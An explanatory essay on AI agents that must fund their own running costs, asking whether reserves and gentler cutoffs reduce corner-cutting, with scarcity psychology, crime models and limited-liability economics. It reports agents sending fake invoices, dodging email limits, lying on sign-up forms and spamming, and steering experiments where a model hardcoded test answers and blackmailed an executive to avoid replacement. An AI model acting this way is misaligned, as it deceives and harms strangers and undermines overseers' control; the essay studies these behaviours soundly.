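# Slack, Reserves and Budget Rules for AI Agents That Pay Their Own Way

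## Self-funding agents and the case for giving them slack

A self-funding agent is an AI agent that must cover its own running costs from what it earns or from money others have given it. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its situation, takes an action such as sending an email or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats. Usually a person or company pays for this. A self-funding agent pays from its own balance, often held in a cryptocurrency wallet, and stops when the balance runs out. People build such agents for profit, as experiments, and sometimes on principle. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for example, is a blueprint for using blockchains to make agents independent of human sponsors. During 2026, tens of thousands of self-funding agents looked for work on the open internet, but most found no customers.

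An agent that shuts down when its money runs out has a reason to get more by any means available, including some that harm other people. One possible remedy, drawn from research on poor households and struggling firms, is to leave the agent more money than it strictly needs, so that a bad week is not an emergency. It is uncertain whether this works for AI agents. Few experiments have varied an agent's reserve directly, and much of the case rests on theoretical models or findings about people and firms, which may not carry over.

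### How the money moves

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At the lowest a sponsor pays for everything. At the next the agent holds funds, buys its own services and covers its costs, though whoever hosts it can still switch it off. Above that come agents that copy themselves onto new machines faster than anyone can take the copies down, and finally agents that also rewrite their own strategies and code. Paying one's way begins at the second level, where the test is a break-even condition:

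$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period, say a week, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is its operating cost over the same period. This cost includes inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and money wasted on failures and retries. Qu and colleagues call an agent "self-funding" only if it meets the condition. Most agents that have to pay their way do not meet it, and the obligation to pay is what matters for how they behave.

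The cost of inference is easy to underestimate. Smith (2026), in *DigDig*, summarises a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and others which found that agentic coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) as chatting about code. An agent uses so many because it re-reads the whole history of its task before each new action. It therefore pays both to think and to double-check its work.

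The break-even condition concerns only averages. Suppose a hypothetical agent costs $1 a day and receives either $70 or nothing, with equal odds, at the end of each thirty-day month. It expects $35 a month against costs of $30, so it meets the condition. But if it starts with $40, there is a one-in-two chance that its first month brings in nothing, leaving it with $10 and forcing it to stop ten days into the next. If it starts with $100, its balance would fall to $10 only after three empty months in a row, a one-in-eight chance. This is why Qu and colleagues have the agent keep reserves "to absorb variance and failures", and why the ruin probability, the chance that the balance ever reaches zero, depends on the reserve as well as the average.

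The platform build or die ran real agents on these terms from at least February 2026. Each had a virtual machine, a wallet, a public web address and an email inbox. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026), by the platform's operator, describes how they were funded. An owner paid in a deposit, which covered the model calls, machine time and transaction fees for each "wake cycle", in which the agent looked at its state, planned and acted. The agent could earn income by offering small web services at about a cent per call. As of April 2026, the eight highest-spending public agents had spent $51.73 over 3,268 cycles, or about 1.6 cents a cycle. One of them, bridge-tracker, sold data on transfers between blockchains. It had spent $6.96 and taken 32 paid calls at a listed price of one cent, earning less than a twentieth of its costs. Asked whether an agent can earn money, the operator answered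 "Yes — and many do", but earning money doesn't mean that an agent covers its costs.

An agent on build or die could no longer wake once its balance reached zero. Its owner then had 24 hours to top up the deposit before the operator released the machine and turned the agent's profile into a memorial. By May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* held 66 of these memorials. Owners had killed some of the agents, and others had run out of money, including one that had gone through 950 cycles. The platform has since stopped too, and by October 2026 its homepage, *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, carried the notice "Season One is offline".

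### Slack, reserve, runway and cutoff

Slack means resources beyond what current plans need, left uncommitted to absorb errors and shocks. It can be time or computing capacity as well as money. A reserve is a stated sum held back to cover bad periods, and it is the form of slack that a budget can specify. An agent that has $15 but plans to spend it all on advertising has no reserve and no slack.

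Runway is the time an agent can keep running at its current rate of loss before its balance reaches zero. The same sum buys some agents much more runway than others. The biggest spender in build or die's April table, a service that checked whether websites were up, had used $7.65 in 37 days, so another $5 would have kept it going for about 24 days. In the platform's launch notice, *build or die*, Raven mentions another agent that spent $11 a day on a more expensive model and lasted less than a week. The same $5 would have kept that agent going for about 11 hours. An agent can also lengthen its runway without new money by waking less often.

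Build or die graded its agents by runway, and the standard text on their profiles suggests how the operator expected shortage to affect them. An agent with three days or more, such as *hulk*, was described as having a comfortable margin to plan. One with less than three days, such as *mook*, was supposed to save on inference and look for revenue, and one with less than a day, such as *paid-apijj*, was in "triage mode". This wording comes from a template, so it is not evidence of how the agents behaved. Other designers direct attention to the balance at all times. In Dutch AI Agency's *survival experiment*, a timer wakes the agents every half hour with the question of what would extend the runway right now. That comes close to instructing them to tunnel, which means neglecting everything but the pressing shortage.

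The cutoff is the rule that ends or suspends an agent when its balance or performance falls below a set level. Some cutoffs are harsher than others. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a design in which code on a blockchain debits the agent for each cycle and rejects the cycle, without any human decision, if the account is below a "survival floor". In *I'm an AI. I Have 90 Days to Build a Profitable Business*, AgentForge (2026) describes a cutoff by date. An agent with costs of $300 a month shuts down its own server after 90 days unless the business is profitable, even if it still has money. Build or die's day of grace was milder. The rule at iLands, a platform that was still running in December 2026, is milder still, because an agent with nothing left enters a recoverable state called Deep Rest.

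Smith (2026), a journalist whom iLands agents had been emailing, reposted founder Kaixin Tang's account of the terms. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits, worth about a dollar per thousand, and spend about 230 a day on average, so they can last roughly two to six weeks without income. Of more than 27,000 agents, 173 were in Deep Rest, and the company was covering much of the real cost. By late October the platform had grown to 77,508 active agents, according to iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*.

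Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with slack. A credit line will also carry an agent through a bad month, but repaying it makes later months tighter. A spending cap limits what an agent can spend but doesn't give it any more money. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI operator has sixty days and a prepaid card with $100 on it. The card protects the person who supplied it, but the agent has slack only if its plans need less than the full $100. A padded request, such as asking for $500 when $300 is needed, does produce spare money, but by misleading whoever sets the budget. With a reserve, both sides know the amount and its purpose. Rewarding padded requests would teach agents the kind of deception that slack is meant to reduce.

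### Corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means making or saving money by deceiving others, taking risks that others bear, or skipping checks. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that produced examples. The company gave each of seven models a computer and a bank account with $300, and told it to make as much money as it could in 72 hours. The agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 opened a shop called CodeProbe, which sold audits of public software repositories.

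The agent's deception was easy to see. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits that they had not ordered and it had not carried out. It was also reckless with email. When its mail service limited outgoing messages, the agent bought a subscription to another service and sent 113 more, until that account was blocked too. This bothered the recipients and put the mail services' reputations at risk. Skipped checks are harder for outsiders to detect. In a shop like CodeProbe, skipping them would mean selling an audit without confirming that the listed faults are in the code, because each confirmation requires another paid call to the model.

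Money may not affect these kinds of conduct in the same way. Skipping a check saves inference directly, so a shortage of compute should increase skipped checks first. A false invoice brings in revenue, so an agent may send one at any balance. A study that counts only lies could miss most or all of a reserve's effect.

CodeProbe's agent was not short of compute. Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for inference on top of the agents' balances, and the seven agents together finished with $1,740 of their original $2,100. In an earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave a single agent unlimited tokens and $350 for 24 hours, and the company says that agent also lied and spammed. Telling an agent to make money or grow a business seems to be enough to cause some corner-cutting. The case for slack therefore depends only on how much more corner-cutting shortage causes.

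### The argument for slack

Set out in steps, the case is this:

1. Shortage makes self-funding agents cut corners more than they otherwise would.
2. A larger reserve or a gentler cutoff removes the part of the corner-cutting that shortage causes.
3. Doing so costs less, in lost effort and new misconduct, than it saves.

Therefore the budgets of self-funding agents should include slack.

The claim about shortage would be weakened if agents that differed only in their balance cut corners equally often, or if the poorer ones did so less. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a small pilot that points that way. The experimenter told one agent that it had 10,000 tokens left and another that it had a million, warned both that they would die at zero, and had a second model simulate the internet. The poor agent kept to lawful methods and earned nothing. The rich one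 invented a name, a birth date and an address for a site that asked for its real identity, and claimed work experience it did not have. There was only one run of each, and the comparison is not clean, because the richer agent got much further into sign-up forms, where it had more opportunities to lie, and both agents concluded early on that their world was simulated. Still, the result is the reverse of what the claim predicts. A proper test would have to count misconduct per opportunity as well as per run.

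Any misconduct that does occur may also have a cause other than a shortage of funds. Qu and colleagues expect an agent that optimises for sustained revenue to drift toward illicit work if that work pays better. An agent that cheats for this reason will keep cheating even when it has ample reserves.

Even if shortage does matter, a reserve might not help, because the agent spends it and is soon as short as before, or because the pressure comes from the instruction to survive rather than the account balance. Misconduct that continues unchanged after a top-up or under a softer rule would count against the second premise. iLands is a difficult case for defenders of slack because its agents begin with weeks of runway and face a reversible cutoff, yet they still flooded inboxes. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) records over a dozen sales pitches in three days, most of them for around $25.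 *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) cites the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who received about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for money in one way or another. Tang replied that the company had found no platform directive behind the messages.

*Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Koebler was still getting several emails a day from agents in December, including one from an agent with 601 credits left, less than three days' worth at the average rate. Tang also brought agents that had run out of money back online after Koebler asked about them, so the cutoff was less strict in practice than the rules stated. But nobody ran a second iLands with a strict cutoff for comparison, and the spam there might have been worse.

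The operator of build or die argued against slack, saying that without a budget that can kill it, an agent re-reads and re-checks forever and never ships anything, and that agents that must pay or die "ship faster" than the same model without a kill switch. The operator gave no figures and had a product to sell, but the worry is reasonable. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, nearly every agent slept through most of its 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours straight, although sleeping saved nothing on inference. An agent with money can also buy the means to do harm, as CodeProbe did with its second mail subscription. The third premise fails if well-funded agents idle so much, or do so much more damage while awake, that the gain in honesty is not worth having.

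The result of that calculation depends partly on who does it. The agent's owner bears the loss from wasted effort, while strangers bear the harm from false invoices and spam, so an owner who looks only at the agent's accounts may refuse a reserve that would be better overall. There are also alternatives to slack. After the complaints, iLands added an unsubscribe link and began reviewing limits on how often its agents may write to people. Such limits apply however much money an agent has.

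## How the psychology of scarcity explains slack

The premise that shortage makes agents cut corners draws on research on people. In *Recent insights about inequality offered by behavioral science*, the psychologist Eldar Shafir describes two older kinds of explanation for why poor people borrow at high interest or miss appointments. One held that the poor adapt sensibly to bad circumstances, such as unreliable transport, and the other blamed their education or character. Shafir and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proposed instead that having too little changes how anyone thinks. If so, a comfortable person who became poor tomorrow would start making many of the same mistakes, and a poor person with some slack would make fewer of them.

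In *Scarcity* (2013), Mullainathan and Shafir define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need", which covers time as well as money. This definition is hard to apply to self-funding agents because it depends on how much one feels one needs. An agent told to earn as much as it can has no fixed level of need, so it is unclear what balance would count as enough.

### Tunnelling and the packed suitcase

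In this account, a shortage captures attention, because someone with more bills than money has to keep deciding which to pay. That helps with the immediate problem, and the poor people in Shafir's studies knew prices better than richer people did. But attention is limited, so everything else gets less of it, including any later problems caused by today's solution. Shafir compares this effect, called tunnelling, to an air traffic controller who concentrates on a possible collision and neglects the other planes. Mullainathan and Shafir also say that scarcity reduces thinking power in general. They call this reduced bandwidth and compare it to a laptop slowed by too many open programs.

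Shafir explains slack with a suitcase. Someone packing a large suitcase who thinks of another item only has to decide whether it is worth having. With a small suitcase, the packer must also decide what to take out, and must do this for every new item. The spare room in the large suitcase is slack, and it saves the packer from weighing every trade-off. It also makes mistakes less harmful, because a badly chosen item doesn't push out anything essential.

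Slack saves attention, but that helps only a mind whose attention can run short. Slack also makes errors easier to absorb, which is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent that costs $1 a day to run wastes $5 on a useless dataset. If it had $100, it can still run for 95 days. If it had $6, it has one day left to find a customer.

### The spare operating room

Mullainathan and Shafir's best-known example of slack is a hospital in Missouri that left one operating room unscheduled. Dempsey (2008), a former vice-president of surgical and emergency services there, gives the hospital's own figures. St. John's Regional Health Center in Springfield had 34 operating rooms, including eight for outpatient surgery, and performed about 31,000 operations a year. Planned operations filled almost the whole schedule, so unplanned ones had to wait until the planned list ended around 5 p.m. or bump planned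 patients. Staff operated late into the night, and some patients stayed in intensive care because they were still waiting for surgery.

In October 2002 Eugene Litvak, a professor of operations management, argued to the hospital that it should separate planned from unplanned work. A group of trauma surgeons gave up their reserved time for a 30-day trial, and in November the hospital set a room aside for unplanned cases. Nobody could book it before 6 a.m. on the day of surgery. Surgeons ranked cases by urgency, from those that needed the next available room to those that could wait 24 hours. Managers wanted the room in use no more than 60% of the time, so that it would have capacity for unusually busy days.

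The hospital did more surgery with one room held back than it had with every room booked. Volume between 7 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. rose by 5.1%, the need for rooms after 3 p.m. fell by 45%, and overtime dropped from almost 6% to 2.3%. DayBack, a scheduling software company, repeats the book's larger figure for the increase in surgery, 7 to 11%. Even the trauma surgeons who had given up their time earned 4.5% more, because their remaining hours had become more predictable. Dempsey also reports that surgery grew by 33% over five years, but the hospital made other changes in that period, so the growth can't all be attributed to the spare room. There was no comparison hospital, and Dempsey had moved to PatientFlow Technology by the time of the report.

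A schedule without gaps guarantees disruption, whatever a person's state of mind, because emergencies as a whole arrive fairly steadily even though each one is unpredictable. An AI agent that commits its whole balance to planned purchases has the same problem, whatever happens inside the model. When a price rises or a payment fails, the agent has to cancel a planned purchase.

Litvak's work also suggests spreading out demand as an alternative to holding more in reserve. Hospitals caused some of their own overcrowding by bunching planned surgery on certain days, as Undark (2019) reports, and Cincinnati Children's Hospital avoided a $100 million expansion by smoothing out demand. An agent whose server, domain and data subscriptions all renew on the same day might likewise need a smaller reserve if it spread out the dates.

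### Whether shortage makes people think worse

The claim about bandwidth is more ambitious. Mullainathan and Shafir tested it with Jiaying Zhao at a New Jersey shopping mall. Shoppers imagined that their car needed a repair, with insurance covering half, and thought about how they would decide whether to pay for it. They then solved Raven's matrices, pattern puzzles common in IQ tests. When the repair cost $300, the richer and poorer halves of the sample did about equally well. When it cost $3,000, the poorer half did significantly worse. Mullainathan and Shafir put the effect at 13 to 14 IQ points, more than people lose after a night without sleep.

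*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and Zhao, 2013) reports a field study of real shortage, and Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Scarcity* describes its design. Indian sugarcane farmers receive their income in a lump sum once or twice a year, so the same farmer is poor before the harvest and well off after it. The farmers did worse on Raven's matrices before the harvest than after they had been paid. Comparing farmers with themselves removed differences in schooling and ability. Harvest dates also varied between farmers, so the researchers could rule out weather and seasonal events as explanations.

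Later replications have mostly failed to support the claim that scarcity reduces thinking power. *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2012) found that people with a small budget in one task were mentally tired in the next. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 studies, including this one, with samples averaging about five times the original size, and could not reproduce the fatigue result. In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated their own experiments. They again found that scarcity led to greater focus and more borrowing, but the fatigue result ran in the opposite direction, according to the entry *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* in FORRT's online replication atlas.

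O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 experiments, each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*. Only four gave significant results, and in six the effect was in the opposite direction. Collins (2022) points out in *Replicating scarcity* that one of the 20, a version of the mall study, showed no significant effect. He thinks it is time to stop telling the story about car repairs and IQ.

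Three of the four findings that held up concern money. Feeling short of cash changed how much people borrowed and made them prefer possessions to experiences. A sudden loss of income shortened the period they took into account. The fourth finding linked economic insecurity to physical pain.

Mullainathan, Shafir and two co-authors replied that the audit mischaracterised their field and pointed out errors in its data analysis. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022) fixed these errors in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, with little effect on the results. They also withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original ones, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original findings had been null results. That leaves four successful replications among 17 originally positive findings. The audit did not test the findings about farmers, because it included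 only studies that could be run online.

### The dispute over tunnelling

People who focus more on a scarce resource are tunnelling only if they also neglect something else. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) argues that the evidence for neglect comes mainly from the 2012 experiments, and that the rules of the games used in them explain it better than tunnelling does.

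In the central experiment, players shot blueberries at targets on a screen. "Poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had 15. When nobody could borrow, the poor players took longer to aim and scored 2.31 points per shot, against 1.67 for the rich players. The rich players' later shots lowered their average, because each level had only seven targets and later shots earned less. On the first three shots of a level, which both groups had, the poor averaged 2.63 points and the rich 2.53. That difference was not significant, so the overall gap is not clear evidence that scarcity improved focus. The poor players also borrowed more when the game allowed it, mainly because they ran out of shots far more often.

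In a new version of the game, tho Pesch and colleagues gave poor and rich players equally frequent choices about the future. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure against a "drought" that might destroy later points. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were scams. Players who neglected the future should have passed up the good policies, but the poor bought 4.74 of the eight on average and the rich 4.92, which the researchers counted as equivalent. The poor were also less likely to buy the scams.

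Pesch and colleagues suggest that a small budget may give people a different task rather than a special mindset. A diner with little money has to add up the prices on a menu, which a richer diner can ignore. This explanation would apply to software without any theory of its psychology. An agent with $3 must choose between checking its work and paying for its server, while an agent with $300 can do both.

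Even if scarcity theory is right, it explains only some kinds of corner-cutting. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* summarises the theory as predicting that reduced bandwidth makes people more impatient but also more averse to risk. So it could explain why a poor agent skips checks or ignores later costs, but if poor agents also take wild gambles, something else must explain that.

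### What could carry over to a language model

The explanation that worry about money takes up part of a person's limited mental capacity does not transfer directly to language models. A model does not tire, and it does not worry about money between runs, because it computes only when someone runs it. It also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether its balance is $2 or $2,000.

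Shortage can still make a model's work worse in simpler ways. An agent that is saving money may use fewer reasoning tokens, skip its checks or switch to a cheaper model. If its prompt keeps showing the balance, the agent may also use some of its reasoning on that, which is the closest parallel to tunnelling.

An agent might also learn how to respond to scarcity from the text its model was trained on. According to *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a model first learns to predict human writing, including novels, news and forum posts. Representing a character as desperate helps it predict what that character will do next. Developers then train the model to play an AI assistant, and it draws on what it has learned about people to fill in whatever that training left unspecified. An agent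 running out of money might then act as desperate people do in stories, even if it doesn't feel desperate. The study does not claim that the model feels anything.

### The "desperate" and "calm" vectors

They looked for such representations in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, spread over 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. As the model processed each story, they recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer, and averaged them from the 50th token onward. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

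$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{a}_k$$

The researchers subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what is distinctive about this one. They then removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The vector for "desperate" is connected with money. It raises the probability of the words "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt". It also matched the model's activations on a message from a user with no job, no savings and an eviction notice, although the message did not name the emotion.

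To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it works:

$$h' = h + s\,N\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $N$ is the typical size of activations at that layer, and $s$ is the strength. At a strength of 0.05, the push is one-twentieth of the typical size. A negative strength suppresses the emotion.

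One test used seven coding tasks in which no legitimate program could pass all the checks. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. As the strength of "desperate" rose from −0.1 to +0.1, cheating rose from about 5% of attempts to about 70%. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating at about 65% when the researchers suppressed it and about 10% when they strengthened it. On one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering. With "desperate" at +0.05 or "calm" at −0.05, it cheated every time, and reversing the sign of either one eliminated the cheating.

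In the blackmail test, the model played Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version suspected it was being tested so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Attempts with blackmail |
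|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Unpleasant emotions did not always increase misconduct. Strengthening "sad" reduced blackmail, as did strengthening "happy". Suppressing "nervous" increased it, and the model then wrote confidently and with few moral reservations. Strengthening "calm" also had a drawback, because it made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong.

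These experiments raised and lowered the vectors artificially. The evidence that a shortage of resources does so naturally is much weaker. In a coding session at Anthropic, "desperate" became active and "happy" fell when the model wrote in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens and had to be efficient, with tasks still unfinished. The shrinking token budget did activate "desperate" in this one session, but the researchers chose the session as an illustration. They did not rerun it with a larger budget, and they do not report that the model cheated in it.

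The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and a separate search for a lasting emotional state found nothing convincing. A farmer may worry about money all day, but a model's "desperation" seems to depend on what it is reading and writing at the time. If so, frequently reminding an agent of its runway, as Dutch AI Agency did every half hour, may repeatedly trigger that "desperation".

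### Worse judgement or different choices

Shortage could make an agent behave badly in two ways. It may impair the agent's judgement, so that it overlooks costs and makes mistakes. Or it may leave the agent's reasoning intact but change which actions it treats as fitting, much as a novelist lets a ruined man do things that a comfortable one would not. The studies of shoppers and farmers concern the first effect, while the experiments on Claude bear mainly on the second.

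The steered model cheated on the list of numbers after noticing that the test lists all rose in regular steps. Its program used a formula for the sum of such a series instead of adding up the numbers. The program checked at most the first ten numbers for the pattern, so it would give a wrong answer for any list that followed the pattern that far but broke it later. The model's reasoning showed no sign of panic, so someone reading it for signs of distress would have missed the cause of the cheating.

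Judgement did suffer in some of the other runs. With "calm" suppressed, the model's reasoning became frantic and broke into capital letters. With "angry" at full strength, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. But these were extreme states, and the coding and blackmail tests were not designed to measure competence. A direct test would be to tell some agents that they were nearly broke and others that they were rich, then give them all the same number of tokens to think with and the same mix of tasks, only some of which could be solved honestly. If shortage impairs judgement, the poor agents should do worse on the solvable tasks. If it changes which actions they consider acceptable, they should do as well as the rich agents on those tasks but cheat more on the impossible ones.

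The two problems also need different remedies. An agent that makes mistakes because it is saving tokens needs a larger compute budget, whether or not anyone tells it about the money. If an agent cheats because cheating seems to fit a desperate situation, a reserve can help only if the agent knows about it. Even then, a prompt that dwells on death at zero might make the situation seem desperate at any balance. Rewording the prompt might therefore provide some of the benefit of a reserve for less money. But too much reassurance could backfire, since the model blackmailed more when it was less nervous and flattered more when it was calm.

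## Why an agent close to its cutoff has reason to gamble

Simple arithmetic, rather than scarcity theory, can explain why an agent might take a wild gamble as its balance runs out. Even if the agent's judgement is sound, a reckless or dishonest move may be its only chance of staying in business.

### A $50 bill

Suppose a hypothetical agent sells code audits and has a $50 server bill due after tonight's job. If it can't pay, it shuts down. Doing the job honestly earns $10 for certain. The agent could instead take on several jobs and invent the findings. With probability 0.3 nobody notices and it gains $40. Otherwise the customers complain, and refunds and fees cost it $20. The shortcut loses money on average:

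$$0.3 \times 40 - 0.7 \times 20 = -2$$

Suppose also that the agent puts staying in operation first and money second. Its best choice then depends on how much money it has before the job.

| Balance before the job | After honest work | After the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30, can't pay | 30% chance of $60, can pay; otherwise $0, can't pay |
| $60 | $70, can pay | 30% chance of $100, can pay; otherwise $40, can't pay |
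| $100 | $110, can pay | 30% chance of $140, otherwise $80; can pay either way |

With $20, the agent is certain to be shut down if it works honestly, and only the shortcut can save it. With $60, honest work is safe and the shortcut carries a 70% chance of shutdown. With $100, the agent can pay the bill either way, so it compares average earnings and works honestly, because honest work earns $10 on average and the shortcut loses $2.

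With its goals unchanged, the agent cheats when it starts with $20 and works honestly when it starts with $60. Honest work covers the bill from a starting balance of $40, so another $20 would be enough to remove the poorer agent's reason to cheat. Real bills and earnings are less predictable, which makes the right reserve harder to calculate.

Now suppose customers are less careful, and the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.6. It then earns $16 on average:

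$$0.6 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 20 = 16$$

The agent with $100 now prefers the shortcut, because it pays better and can't cause a shutdown. The agent with $60 still works honestly, because cheating would bring a 40% chance of shutdown. Giving that agent another $40 would lead it to take the shortcut. A reserve removes the survival motive for misconduct but leaves the profit motive, and here only the fear of shutdown kept the agent from cheating for profit.

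### The desperation threshold

Biologists worked out the same logic for animals. In 1981 David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that has to eat enough by nightfall to survive until morning. The bird should feed where the supply of food is steady if it expects to have just enough, and where the supply varies if it expects to fall short. A bird that expects to fall short can only be saved by an unusually good haul, and missing the target by a lot is no worse than missing it by a little. Experiments on animals have given this rule only limited support.

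De Courson and Nettle (2021) applied the idea to crime in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* In their model, simulated individuals repeatedly choose between working alone, cooperating in a group and exploiting a cooperating group. Working alone breaks even. Cooperating gains 0.2 units a round, as long as nobody in the group exploits the others. Exploiting gains 5 units with probability two-thirds and loses 10 units otherwise, so it breaks even on average. Anyone who ends a round below zero suffers an extra penalty. De Courson and Nettle call zero the desperation threshold, a level of resources below which it is extremely damaging to fall.

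They then calculated the best action at every level of resources. Individuals near or below the threshold should exploit others, however trustworthy those others are, because no other action can raise them above it in one step. Individuals well above the threshold should cooperate if they can trust the people around them and work alone if they can't.

Larger fines hardly changed this result. Doubling the fine to 20 units makes exploitation lose more than 3 units on average, but someone who will be below the threshold anyway has little more to lose. In some of the simulated populations, very large fines increased exploitation, because they pushed people who had tried it once so far below the threshold that they had to keep exploiting. Fining a nearly bankrupt AI agent could have the same effect. Raising the chance of punishment worked slightly better than raising the fine.

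When resources tended strongly to return to the average by themselves, individuals also had to be much worse off before exploitation became their best choice. By the same reasoning, a gentler cutoff should weaken the motive to gamble. If missing the $50 bill only suspended the agent until it found more money, an agent with $20 could still recover through honest work.

De Courson and Nettle also looked at punishments so small or unlikely that exploiting others brings a net gain on average. The best policy is then to exploit others when desperately poor or comfortably rich, and to refrain only in the middle, where a fine would push a person below the threshold. The agent in the example follows the same pattern when its shortcut succeeds 60% of the time.

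This argument depends on a threshold, and De Courson and Nettle accept that nobody has shown such thresholds to be widespread in human life. A self-funding agent does have one, because its rules set a cutoff. It is less certain that a language model will act as if crossing that cutoff matters.

People do respond to a threshold when an experiment creates one. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (2023), Radkani, Holton and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 1,000 British and American adults played for points worth real money. In the third, an attempted theft was equally likely to gain 10 points or to lose 15 (30 in a harsher version), so stealing lost points on average. Some players also forfeited 20 cents for each round they spent below 200 points. Being below 200 roughly tripled these players' odds of stealing, but made no difference for players without the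 penalty. This comparison separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of having few points. Contrary to the model, the 30-point fine seemed to deter some thefts, though the evidence was weak.

Outside the laboratory the pattern is less clear. For *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) surveyed 472 French and British adults every month for a year. Participants made hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and various smaller guaranteed sums. People who felt less secure took fewer risks, up to a point, but those who felt least secure took more again. This V-shape appeared when the researchers measured how much people feared destitution or losing their home or job, but not when they compared people's income with their unavoidable costs. If AI agents resemble people in this, what an agent reads about its situation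 may matter more than its actual balance.

A language model's reckless play also may not be a calculated response to a threshold. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) describes a game that tripled the stake 30% of the time and otherwise took it, for an average loss of 10 cents on every dollar bet. The prompts contained up to five optional passages, two of which stated the payout and the chance of winning. Across four models, bankruptcies rose from 11.5% of games with none of the passages to 59% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of passages, those that gave both figures led to fewer bankruptcies, but the models still often went broke even though the figures showed that the game was a bad bet. An agent that plays like this isn't gambling to survive, so a reserve wouldn't remove its reason to gamble, and it might gamble the reserve away. Another experiment,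 MemeEconomy, directly tested threats of elimination on AI agents.

### Losses that fall on others

The agent in the example could always pay for its own failures. A poorer one could not. Suppose an agent has $2 and no bill to worry about. If it invents an audit and the customers complain, it can hand over only $2 of the $20 it owes, and the customers or the payment company must absorb the other $18. Its average gain from the shortcut is now

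$$0.3 \times 40 - 0.7 \times 2 = 10.60$$

This is more than the $10 from honest work. The shortcut is no more productive than before, but most of its cost now falls on other people. Economists call this limited liability, meaning that the agent's losses are capped and others bear the rest.

The standard case is a firm with heavy debts. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, explains that the firm's owners benefit if a risky project succeeds, while the lenders bear the loss if it fails. The owners may therefore favour risky projects even when these destroy value overall. Economists call this risk-shifting. They call it gambling for resurrection when a firm on the verge of failure does it in the hope that a big win will rescue it.

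Limited liability also makes it hard to motivate an agent to prevent accidents. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) models a manager running a project that occasionally causes a large loss, such as an oil spill. Precautions make these losses rarer, but nobody else can observe whether the manager takes them. Whoever designs the manager's contract can see only the accidents, so the contract has to motivate care by penalising the manager when they happen.

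How costly they have to be depends on what the manager gains by neglecting precautions. Let $X$ be the size of the project, $B$ the manager's gain from neglect per unit of size and time, and $\Delta\lambda$ the resulting increase in the rate of accidents. Neglect gains the manager $XB$ in each period and adds $\Delta\lambda$ to the chance of an accident. Care is worthwhile only if an accident costs the manager at least $XB/\Delta\lambda$. But the manager can't lose more than $W$, the value of everything it can still expect to receive. So the contract can motivate care only if

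$$W \geq X\,\frac{B}{\Delta\lambda}$$

Suppose an AI agent saves $2 a day by skipping its checks, and this raises the daily chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%. To deter the agent from skipping them, an accident must cost it at least $2 / 0.01 = $200. If the agent's whole future is worth only $50 to it, no penalty is large enough, and it will skip the checks. Its motive is the same whether an accident would cost outsiders $500 or $5 million, because the calculation includes only the agent's own losses. Rare accidents are especially hard to prevent with penalties. If skipping checks added only a tenth of a percentage point to the daily risk, the agent would need $2,000 at stake.

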